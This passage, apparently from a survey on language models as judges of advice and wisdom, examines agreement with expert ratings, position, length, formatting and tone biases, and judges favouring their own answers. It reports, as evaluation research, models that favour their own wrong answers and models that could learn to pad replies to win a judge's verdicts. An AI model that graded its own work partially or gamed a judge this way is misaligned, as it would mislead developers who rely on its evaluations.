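When one judge scored five generic qualities, such as empathy and clarity, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the experts' marks. When the same judge scored techniques from the experts' own rating instruments, such as paraphrasing what the other person said, the correlation rose to 0.42. The second prompt was also longer and contained more questions, which may explain part of the rise.

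Hallmen and André also tried quoting the instruments' descriptions of each score level, which added 0.004, no more than the result varies between runs of the judge. In an earlier trial on 30 conversations, the exact wording of the experts' overall question did worse (0.26 to 0.28) than the researchers' paraphrase (0.35). Telling the judge what to look for therefore helped more than describing what a 2 or a 4 looks like. Pasting the manual into a prompt seems unlikely to reproduce the Berlin training, although larger models might make better use of the descriptions.

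Four judges together reached 0.52. This was well short of the noise ceiling, which was only about 0.73 on the teachers' conversations and around 0.9 on the medical ones because each target was a single expert's mark. On the two collections of medical conversations, however, the full system, which also used some data on tone of voice and facial expression, agreed with the experts better than the participants did. It reached 0.49 and 0.52, compared with 0.33 and 0.47 for the people playing the patient or parent and 0.31 and 0.29 for the students' ratings of themselves. Anyone collecting anchor ratings for advice therefore has to decide whose opinion counts, since the person who receives the advice and an expert who watches may disagree a good deal.

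The system was better at ranking conversations than at scoring them. Its average prediction was 3.28 for conversations that the experts had marked 2, and 3.94 for those they had marked 5. Its predictions were off by 0.70 points on average, compared with 0.82 for giving every conversation the average mark. Hallmen and André recommend using it to find the weakest conversations and not to report marks.

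That comparison with a constant guess is useful whenever a study reports a small average error. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had people and a model judge rate the reasoning behind models' forecasts on a five-point scale, and treats the gap of 0.42 points between their ratings as close agreement. But if people gave most of the reasoning about a 4, a judge that gave everything a 4 would also come close.

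### Criteria written for each problem

Experts can also list in advance what a good answer to a particular problem should contain, so that the judge only has to check for each item. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In more than half of the dilemmas, a person asks for advice, for example about whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for something very harmful to +3 for something essential. The judge marks each one as met or not met, and a program adds up the weights. A criterion for Joyce's dilemma might be that the reply asks whether her son wants her to come.

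To test the judges, two experts independently checked whether three models' answers to 100 dilemmas met the criteria. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.75. The researchers then compared each judge with one of the experts using macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies the criteria an answer meets and the ones it doesn't. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.5%.

The two figures are on different scales but can be compared. If two graders mark about the same share of criteria as met, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2. The experts' kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 87.5%, and GPT-5's 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5, because the benchmark reports each judge's result in the category where it did worst. Still, GPT-5 probably agreed with an expert less than another expert did.

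Spending more on the judge made little difference. The 12 judges in the main results all scored between 73.7% and 77.5%, although the most expensive cost about 300 times as much to run as the cheapest. *LexRubric* (2026), which applies the same method to legal exam questions and consultations, found similar agreement. Its judge matched three legal experts on 79% of items, with a kappa of 0.59.

*MoReBench* also tests whether a judge can give high marks to good reasoning for opposite conclusions. This matters for advice because reasonable people might tell Joyce to stay or to go. Six experts wrote weak, middling and strong reasoning about 30 dilemmas, and five others wrote strong reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The judge's scores separated the three levels of quality. The two sets of strong answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be chance. At least with criteria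 like these, the judge's scores didn't simply reflect a preference for one conclusion.

Agreement seems to fall when judges have to form an overall preference. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts compared pairs of research plans, which, like advice, are open-ended. The majority vote of three model judges matched the experts' majority 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the experts' majority only 50% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from just 100 samples.

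Written criteria help model judges because people have already done much of the judging. In *MoReBench*, a philosopher decided which considerations matter and how much, and a second philosopher reviewed the list, so the model's task is closer to reading comprehension. A developer could write criteria for a fixed set of test dilemmas, but writing 20 for every question that users bring to a chatbot would be impractical. The list can also omit an important consideration that a wise adviser would have noticed.

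The highest agreement on advice comes from judges whose developers tuned them against human ratings. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on applying human rights to people's lives, has a judge score advice on comprehension, capability, tone, honesty and harm. Before scoring, the judge must list the constraints on the person that it finds in the text, and it may penalise only advice that conflicts with a listed constraint. The judge reached a kappa of 0.81 with annotators from the regions concerned, but the researchers had repeatedly compared the judge with annotators and revised the scoring guide until agreement was high.

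*HelpBench* (2026), which covers privacy and security advice, describes rewriting the criteria descriptions until the judge's correlation with human scores stopped improving. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes choosing a judge by testing several models against 405 labels from three psychological experts. These are sensible ways to build a judge, but agreement will usually be higher on the ratings used for tuning or selection than on new ones. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge of stories agreed well with people on the set used to select it but disagreed with them on closely matched pairs.

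Tuning can also change what the judge measures. *HelpBench* wrote its criteria with the judge in mind and made the factual ones as objective as possible. Objective criteria suit a question about passwords, but if a developer took the same approach to wisdom and reworded every criterion on which the judge and the raters disagreed, the final list might contain only the parts of wisdom that are easy for a model to check.

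### Proverbs and contested values

Disagreement about values is hard to see in overall quality scores, but a study of proverbs makes it more visible. *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions* (Lejarraga, Wulff and Hertwig, 2026) used Google's Gemma 3 to rate nearly 50,000 proverbs, mostly English and American. The model rated whether each proverb gives guidance and which side it favors on nine questions, such as risk or caution, and autonomy or compliance. Two trained research assistants rated a random sample of 500 in the same way. None of the ratings measured whether a proverb is wise.

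On single proverbs, the model's ratings correlated more strongly with the average of the two people's ratings than the two people's ratings did with each other. Lejarraga and colleagues take this as support for using the model, but it is the uneven comparison Uehara warned about, so it cannot show that the model is better than a person.

The researchers also averaged the ratings on each of the nine questions to see what proverbs recommend as a whole. The model's averages correlated with people's at 0.74, while the two people's averages correlated with each other at 0.84. Nine averages are too few to say how much worse the model did than a second person.

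The model and the raters both rated proverbs as favoring caution over risk, the long term over the short term, honesty over deception, and kindness over malice. They differed most where proverbs contradict one another. The raters judged that proverbs lean towards hierarchy and self-interest, while the model rated them as neutral on these questions or slightly in favor of other people's interests. The model also rated proverbs as leaning towards autonomy, but the raters did not.

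Joyce's dilemma is this kind of case. She has to weigh her own business against her son's needs, and her independence against what a family expects of a grandmother. A judge can agree with people that honesty and kindness are good and still be no help in weighing these. If it finds autonomy in advice where people don't, it may also misjudge whether a reply treats her two options fairly.

The raters scored the sample twice, the second time with a short model-written explanation of each proverb. With the explanations, the raters' correlation with the model on the nine averages rose from 0.69 to 0.74, and their correlation with each other rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The explanations may only have clarified obscure sayings, but they may also have led raters to adopt the model's reading. Human ratings meant to check a judge are therefore safer if the raters haven't seen any model's interpretation.

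### When raters answer a different question

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that human ratings, which this section has so far treated as fixed, can change when the question does. The study included no model judges, but it bears directly on what a judge should learn to match.

Kumar and colleagues began with 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Each post had four replies: the top-rated human comment, another popular one, and one each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers. The researchers call them experts but admit that the word may not strictly apply. Each rater scored the replies to two posts on qualities such as clarity and support, then ranked each post's replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by long-term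 benefit, imagining that the person followed the advice consistently for a few months.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ranked above the human comments on overall effectiveness and long-term benefit, with a larger lead on long-term benefit. The two models were about level on overall effectiveness. GPT-4o ranked higher than GPT-5 on long-term benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The order changed more in a second study. Kumar and colleagues took the top human comment and the GPT-4o reply for 25 of the posts and had a model improve each one twice, once on its own and once using the first raters' suggestions. Another 49 people ranked the four results.

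| Place | Best overall | Most long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human comment, improved by a model alone | GPT-4o reply, improved by a model alone |
| 2 | GPT-4o reply, improved by a model alone | GPT-4o reply, improved with raters' suggestions |
| 3 | GPT-4o reply, improved with raters' suggestions | Human comment, improved by a model alone |
| 4 | Human comment, improved with raters' suggestions | Human comment, improved with raters' suggestions |

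The winner of the first ranking came third in the second. With 49 raters and 25 posts, some of that change could be noise, but the same people rated the same replies both times, and only the question differed.

Suppose a developer collects only ratings of overall quality and tunes a judge until it perfectly reproduces the first column, which shows those ratings. The four kinds of reply make six pairs, and the second column, for long-term benefit, reverses the order of two of them. The judge would therefore be wrong about long-term benefit in a third of the pairs, and validating it against the developer's ratings would not reveal this.

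Editing the judge's prompt to mention long-term benefit might help, but the earlier agreement figures would not apply to the edited prompt, so the developer would need new anchor ratings for the new question. This matters for wisdom because overall preference is the cheapest rating to collect, and a person quickly comparing two replies is unlikely to look ahead two to five years, the period the Berlin interviewers asked a plan to cover.

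Even ratings of long-term benefit are only predictions, because nobody in the study followed the advice for several months. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025) suggests that advice can be persuasive without doing any measurable good. A judge fitted to people's predictions will repeat their mistakes about which advice helps.

### Which parts of wisdom models grade well

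Of the five Berlin criteria, the two about knowledge have the best evidence of agreement between model judges and people. They resemble informativeness and guidance in the mental-health benchmark, where the judges ranked the candidates much as people did. But a judge can still give high marks to text that only looks well informed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes GPT-4o grading models' answers to a written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, with the correct legal analysis in its prompt. Its marks for style and language were similar to the examining committee's, but its marks for substance were very different, because it gave high marks for legal reasoning in which the committee found many weaknesses.

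On context, judges often agreed with people about whether a candidate understood the person's feelings, but agreed poorly about whether its replies were relevant to the problem. On respect for other people's values, the proverb results suggest that a judge will do well where nearly everyone agrees and less well where values conflict, which is where people need advice. The closest evidence on uncertainty is that models recognised intellectual humility less well than other traits. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, however, the judge's scores for handling uncertainty were about as close to people's as its other scores were.

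It is also hard to predict whether a model judge will be more lenient or stricter than people. Judges were too generous in the mental-health study and the Polish exam. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which covers more than 600 debate speeches, they often ranked speeches as people did but gave them lower scores. The judges of research plans were also stricter than the experts. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is lenient and subtract a fixed amount, and each new task needs its own anchor ratings. Many of these judges are several generations old, and newer models may do better, but that would need to be measured too.

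The weaker criteria matter more than an average would suggest, because the Berlin group calls a response wise only if it scores high on all five. Suppose a judge recognises a high-scoring reply 90% of the time on each of the two knowledge criteria and 75% of the time on each of the other three. If its errors were independent, it would recognise only about a third of the wise replies (0.9² × 0.75³ = 0.34). In practice the errors would probably overlap, since a judge that scores a reply high on one criterion may score it high on the others too. It would then recognise more of the wise replies, but also approve more that only sound wise.

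## Do the order, length and style of answers sway the judge?

A pairwise judge reads one of the two replies to Joyce first. If the firm reply wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second, the verdict reflects the order of the replies and gives no information about the advice. Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues described it in 2023, and it was severe in early judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites later studies in which judges changed 25% to 50% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

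### How much order matters now

Newer judges are much steadier. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models in March and April 2026, and for 16 of them counted how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% on MT-Bench to 25% on JudgeBench, but two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench.

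Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared judges from different years on the same pairs of answers. A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted these chance changes from the changes they saw after swapping the order of the answers. The two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed at most 6. Subtracting chance matters for those five because they changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts when they received the same prompt again.

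Position bias can return when a developer switches to a cheaper judge. The same researchers tested eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. All eight had a position bias, although the prompt told them to ignore the order, and the worst changed 24 verdicts per 100. Two of the eight were built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five language models that hardly reacted to order. The experiment cannot show whether the extra training or the lack of a written explanation brought the bias back.

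It is hard to predict whether a judge will favor the first or the second answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), where judges compared summaries, it picked the second answer in both orders on 273 pairs and the first in both orders on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on only one, yet Norman and colleagues found only a slight bias in it on MT-Bench. A bias measured on summaries may therefore run in the opposite direction on advice.

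### The swap test

Suppose a developer shows a judge 100 pairs of replies to dilemmas like Joyce's, each pair in both orders. Each pair has one reply from the firm candidate and one from the candidate that asks questions. In 70 pairs, the same reply wins both times. In 25, the judge picks the reply shown first both times, and in the other 5 it picks the reply shown second both times.

The flip rate is 30%, because the winner changed in 30 of the 100 pairs. The judge also chose the first answer in 120 of its 200 verdicts (once in each of the 70 stable pairs and twice in each of 25 unstable ones). That is 60%, 10 percentage points more than an unbiased judge would. Norman and colleagues would record this as a position bias of 0.10, and they call anything higher severe. Position bias among their 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If the judge had favored the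 first answer in 15 of the unstable pairs and the second in the other 15, the flip rate would still be 30% but the position bias would be zero, so a developer needs both numbers.

Now suppose the questioning candidate wins 40 of the 70 stable pairs and the firm one wins 30. The questioning candidate would have won 65 comparisons (40 + 25) if the developer had always shown it first, but 45 (40 + 5) if the developer had always shown it second, so the order alone would have decided which candidate looked better.

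Averaging the two orders gives the questioning candidate 55%. Counting the unstable pairs as ties gives it 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, which is also 55% if a tie counts as half a win. Either way, neither candidate gains from its position, but the developer pays for twice as many judgments.

However, neither method recovers the missing verdicts. In some of the 30 unstable pairs, one reply may be plainly wiser, and a person might see that at once, but we can't tell from the judge's answers. If those pairs are mostly the difficult dilemmas, the final win rate will depend mainly on the easy ones.

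Some of the 70 stable verdicts may also be luck. If the judge had no real preference on 52 of the pairs and picked the answer shown first 69% of the time, independently in each order, it would pick the answer shown first both times on about 25 of those pairs, the answer shown second both times on about 5, and the same reply both times on the other 22. The first two groups would account for every unstable pair in the example. The other 22 would be stable by chance, so only about 48 of the 70 stable verdicts would reflect a real preference. Repeating each order several times would reveal such pairs, provided the judge's choices vary from run to run.

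A judge can also pass the swap test perfectly while judging by the wrong thing, for example by always picking the longer reply.

### Close calls

Position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to earlier research cited in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). To see why, suppose the judge gives whichever answer comes first one extra point. An answer that is three points better than its rival wins in either position, but one that is half a point better wins only when it comes first.

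The probabilities from the typed decision models fit this account. Lukassen and colleagues changed the prompts in ways that should not have affected the verdict, such as swapping the answers or claiming that most people preferred one of them. In most of these tests, the changes reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%.

Two pieces of good advice, such as the replies to Joyce, are often close in quality. Flip rates from benchmarks where one answer is clearly better may therefore understate how much order affects judgments of advice.

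Order can also affect rubric scoring, even though the judge sees only one reply, because the prompt lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a score's position in that list affected how often judges chose it. The effect appeared across six judges and four datasets and differed from model to model. The remedy, which resembles the swap test, is to repeat the judgment with the list rearranged until every score has appeared equally often in every position. On the Berlin scale of 1 to 7, that takes at least seven judgments for each reply.

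### Length

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers whatever their merit. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites two early studies in which GPT-4 favored longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality.

Longer answers are often better, so a judge that usually picks them is not necessarily biased. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) therefore compares a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. If these are 90% and 60%, the judge's length bias is 30 points. The method needs pairs where the better answer is already known, and those are scarce for advice.

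Norman and colleagues correlated the judges' verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was negligible, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they used a single prompt, and they warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared. The correlation could also be near zero if a judge rewards thorough answers and marks down padded ones, because the two effects could offset each other.

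Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from completeness by editing the answers. Llama and two Gemini models preferred versions with added filler, scoring 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter version left out something in the longer one, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

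The newest judges penalize padding. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers to which a model had added redundant sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, but all five judges from 2026 rejected a better answer once it had been padded, often enough for the researchers to count this as a bias. The standard test, CALM, would have missed this bias. This 2025 benchmark of judge biases, from which the researchers took their method, pads only the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes padding looks robust or even unusually accurate.

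That dislike could be a problem when judging advice. A reply might begin by telling Joyce what she seems to be worried about. This adds no information, and a judge could easily treat it as redundant, but it may convince Joyce that the adviser has listened.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model judge compares a candidate's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports how often the candidate wins. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

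log-odds that the candidate wins = model term + length term + instruction term

- The model term is the candidate's general advantage over the baseline, and it is the same for every instruction.
- The length term depends on how much longer the candidate's answer is than the baseline's. It levels off, so an enormous difference counts for little more than a large one.
- The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder than others and that models cope differently with the hard ones.

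After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero, recalculates the chance of a win on every instruction and averages the results. This estimates how often the candidate would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose the model and instruction terms are both zero and the length term is 0.8. The judge then prefers the candidate 69% of the time, but the length-controlled rate is 50% because the candidate's whole lead came from the length term.

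*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reports that the correction makes the benchmark harder to manipulate with wordy answers and brings its rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models. Resistance to wordiness matters even more if a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, since the model may learn to write longer answers.

The objection is that the regression cannot separate length from whatever comes with it. A candidate that asks Joyce about her son's wishes, mentions the children's mother and suggests a visit will write longer replies because it considers more. If those considerations win comparisons, the regression may attribute the wins to length and remove the credit for them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a study arguing that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. If so, fully correcting for length would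 penalise the broad knowledge that two of the five Berlin criteria reward.

The regression also corrects only a candidate's overall win rate, so it cannot show which of two particular replies is better. For that, a researcher has to make the replies equally long before comparing them. AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval, does this by matching the length of the reference answers to that of the answers under test.

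### ChatGPT against the advice columnists

A 2023 study of personal advice, which the researchers described in an article for The Conversation, compared answers of matched length. The researchers took 50 dilemmas at random from ten well-known advice columns and asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to answer each one. Each of 400 participants saw a dilemma with ChatGPT's reply and the columnist's, without being told who had written which. About three-quarters found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. The raters were people, but the design would work just as well with a model judge.

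ChatGPT's replies were often longer than the columnists', which might have explained the result. The researchers ran the study again and limited ChatGPT's replies to about the same length as the columnists'. Participants still preferred ChatGPT's advice on every quality, so length was not the main reason.

A developer could test a model judge by having it compare the same candidates twice, once at their natural lengths and once at matched lengths. If a candidate's lead disappears at matched lengths, it depended either on length itself or on considerations that the shorter reply had no room for, and the test can't fully separate the two. If the lead remains, as ChatGPT's did, it can't be due to writing more.

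The answers still differed in other ways after their lengths were matched. One dilemma came from a marine biologist who had fallen in love with a man whose career took him to the Rocky Mountains. The columnist began, "What the hell are you talking about?" and urged her to try six months of long distance. ChatGPT acknowledged that the situation was hard, suggested looking for a place that suited both careers, and said the couple might otherwise have to part. Participants may have preferred ChatGPT's judgment or just its kinder tone. Newspaper columnists also write partly to entertain other readers, which puts them at a disadvantage in a comparison of empathy.

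Participants couldn't tell which replies came from a computer. Even so, most said they would rather have a person answer their own dilemmas.

### Formatting and tone

To isolate the effect of style, an experimenter has to change how an answer is written and keep its content the same. Soumik did this by comparing plain prose with markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. The five judges mostly preferred markdown, with biases from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias in the same study never exceeded 0.04. The firm reply to Joyce ends with a budget and a list of steps, which a chatbot would naturally format in markdown, so it would gain more from the formatting than the questioning reply would.

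Human ratings may not correct this preference. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rich formatting and fake references swayed people as well as models. If the people who rate wisdom see formatted replies, their anchor ratings can contain the same preference. Removing the formatting from every reply before anyone rates it is an easy precaution.

Emotional tone is a harder problem. Lukassen and colleagues used 150 questions, mostly from mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, after being told to keep its length and conclusion. The judges from 2026 were at least as sensitive to tone as those from 2024. Across the tests that added padding or changed the tone, the accuracy of the five newer judges fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. Tone also swayed the typed decision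 models. The accuracy of a typical one dropped from 99% to 42% when GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten only the better answer.

The judges may have been partly right to change their verdicts. An angry answer to a sum about two cars begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Rewriting an answer in this tone can make it less clear, and it was the better answer because it was clear. Some rewrites changed almost every language model's verdict and others changed almost none, possibly because certain rewrites made the answers much worse. As Lukassen and colleagues point out, only human judgments of the same answers could settle this.

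When a model is judging advice, it is even less obvious that it should ignore tone. The article in The Conversation notes that someone who doesn't feel heard is less likely to accept advice, so an angry reply to Joyce is a worse reply even if its recommendation is sound. A developer has to decide which features of style should count before calling a judge's reaction to style a bias. Bullet points probably shouldn't count, but kindness probably should, within limits, because a kind reply can still give bad advice.

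### Confidence, hedging and the sound of wisdom

Neither experiment tested hedged wording, and a cheerful tone is only a rough stand-in for warmth. The closest evidence is research cited in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), in which judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justified the choice by praising the writing. Research cited in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) suggests that judges may also favor familiar text, which could be one cause of self-preference.

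For most tasks, the main worry is that confident wording will sway the judge. When a judge rates wisdom, stock phrases of caution and respect can mislead it just as easily. The table gives examples for four of the skills Johnson and colleagues list.

| Skill | Wording that suggests it | Advice that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | "I can't know everything about your family." | Tells Joyce which missing fact would change the recommendation |
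| Perspective seeking | "Your son will have his own feelings about this." | Suggests asking him whether he wants her to move in |
| Context adaptability | "Every situation is different." | Points out that a new business may not survive her absence |
| Viewpoint balancing | "There are good arguments on both sides." | Proposes a visit that helps him without closing the business |

A candidate could add all four sentences from the middle column to the firm reply and still tell Joyce to keep the business, for the same reasons.

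A developer can measure how far such phrases sway a judge by having it score four versions of the same reply: the original, one with only the phrases added, one with only substance added, and one with both. Neutral sentences make up any difference in length. Suppose the judge gives the original a 3 on the Berlin scale, the version with phrases a 4.2 and the version with substance a 3.8. The phrases alone then add 1.2 points and the better advice only 0.8, so the judge is rewarding wise-sounding wording more than wise advice. Human wisdom raters should score the same four versions, because the phrases may sway them too.

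A developer who notices that the phrases raise scores might overcorrect by instructing the judge to ignore hedging. But some hedges are part of good advice. Joyce can use a statement like "I would change my mind if your son has other help", and a judge that discounts uncertain language might miss it.

### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published guidance on checking model judges for these problems. The guidance warns that judges can favor long and confident answers, react to the order of options and give too much weight to grammar and formatting, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Google concludes that model judges "are not objective arbiters of truth" and recommends a three-part audit.

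A developer can first check a judge's stability by giving it the same output several times and measuring how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. This check detects noise but can miss bias completely. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, yet its agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.992, partly because it kept choosing by position. To detect this bias, a developer also has to swap the order of the answers.

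The audit then measures how well the judge agrees with human experts, corrected for chance agreement. An earlier Chrome for Developers course, *Build an expert judge*, adds that the experts should first refine the criteria until they agree with one another about what passes, which may be the slowest step when the criteria are for wisdom.

Google suggests having at least two models judge the same output to see where they disagree. This helps when one model has an unusual bias, but not when both react to the same feature of the output. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the typed decision models and the language models from 2026 tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

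Google also recommends giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that clear formatting or polished writing does not raise the other scores. It calls this spillover a halo effect, and the Berlin researchers took the same precaution with their raters. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) gives reason to worry about halo effects in models. It found that many widely used judges do not faithfully apply the scoring schemes they receive. It tested this partly by checking whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the separate criteria.

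Asking separate questions may not be enough, however. Lukassen and colleagues also asked the typed decision models about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail one at a time, and averaged the answers. Across all the tests, averaging changed a model's average bias by about four points per 100 at most, and emotional tone still swayed all eight models. Criteria as broad as helpfulness leave room for tone to affect every answer, and a narrower question, such as whether the reply tells Joyce to ask her son what he wants, would leave less.

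## Do judges favour their own answers?

A developer with one strong model may use it both to write advice and to grade it. Suppose the model wrote the questioning reply to Joyce and then judged it better than the firm one. The model may be favouring its own work, or the questioning reply may be better. The win rate doesn't show which explanation is right, since a model that writes excellent advice should rate its own advice highly.

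### Measuring self-preference

The solution is to keep the reply the same and change the judge. When outside judges rate the same reply, its quality can't explain why the author's rating differs from theirs. The comparison also needs a correction for judges that give everyone high marks:

self-preference = (judge's rating of its own answer − outside judges' rating of that answer) − judge's general generosity

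Generosity is how far the judge's ratings exceed the outside judges' ratings on answers that none of them wrote. Here are two invented judges on the Berlin scale of 1 to 7:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Its rating of its own reply to Joyce | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Outside judges' rating of that reply | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Gap | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Generosity to other writers | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| Self-preference | +0.5 | +0.7 |

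Judge B has a larger self-preference than judge A, because B marks other writers down by 0.9 points and its own reply by only 0.2. Judged by the gap alone, A would appear to favour its own reply and B would not.

A positive result shows that a judge rates its own answers higher than other judges do, which isn't always a mistake. For example, a model that thinks good advice should begin with questions will write answers that way and also reward answers that do the same. Other judges with different tastes may be wrong instead.

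### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference on 620 questions from practising American doctors. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question and then judged the answers. Each judge saw all eight answers in random order and without names, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked them.

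The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank the seven outside judges gave an answer minus the rank its author gave it. Comparing ranks instead of scores removes the effect of some judges scoring more generously than others. The first two columns below are derived from the win rates and average ranks in the study.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place outside judges gave them | Answer Rank Bias | Its score minus outside judges' score |
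|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and usually ranked them below the other models' answers, so a simple win rate would have missed their bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the outside judges often did too, which left little room for it to show a larger bias.

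A judge's overall generosity can obscure whether it favours its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of their rivals. It presumably marked the rivals down even more, as Model B did.

The average of 1.22 is slightly inflated because every judge ranked its own answer along with the others. A judge that moves its own answer up one place pushes the other seven down by a seventh of a place each, on average. The outside judges therefore place every answer a little too low, and correcting for this lowers the average to about 1.07.

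In 200 simulated consultations with a patient, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly change as the conversations got longer. The researchers had not finished their blinded physician review, so the study can't show whether the models judging their own answers or the outside judges were closer to expert opinion.

### When one answer is known to be wrong

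Mathematics and code allow a stricter test, because a program can check which answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, they classed a model's preference for its own answer as legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it wasn't.

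When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its errors were rare. If exactly one answer in each of 100 pairs is correct, and the model's own is correct in 95 of them, a model that always picks its own will choose correctly 95% of the time without ever catching a mistake.

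The 86% may have an explanation other than self-preference. A model that gets a problem wrong probably can't judge answers to it well either, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their data, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers an average 54% chance of being the better one, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 20-point difference can count as self-preference, and that estimate comes from just 20 problems.

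Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods measured remained, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining share was close to zero in mathematics but larger on open-ended tasks, at about a fifth for general requests and a third for questions about truthfulness. Those larger shares are less certain because other models had decided which answer was worse. Most of the judges also date from 2024 or earlier.

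Results are mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, especially when the judge reasoned at length. With the stricter control, reasoning had an inconsistent effect, and self-preference rose in several Qwen models.

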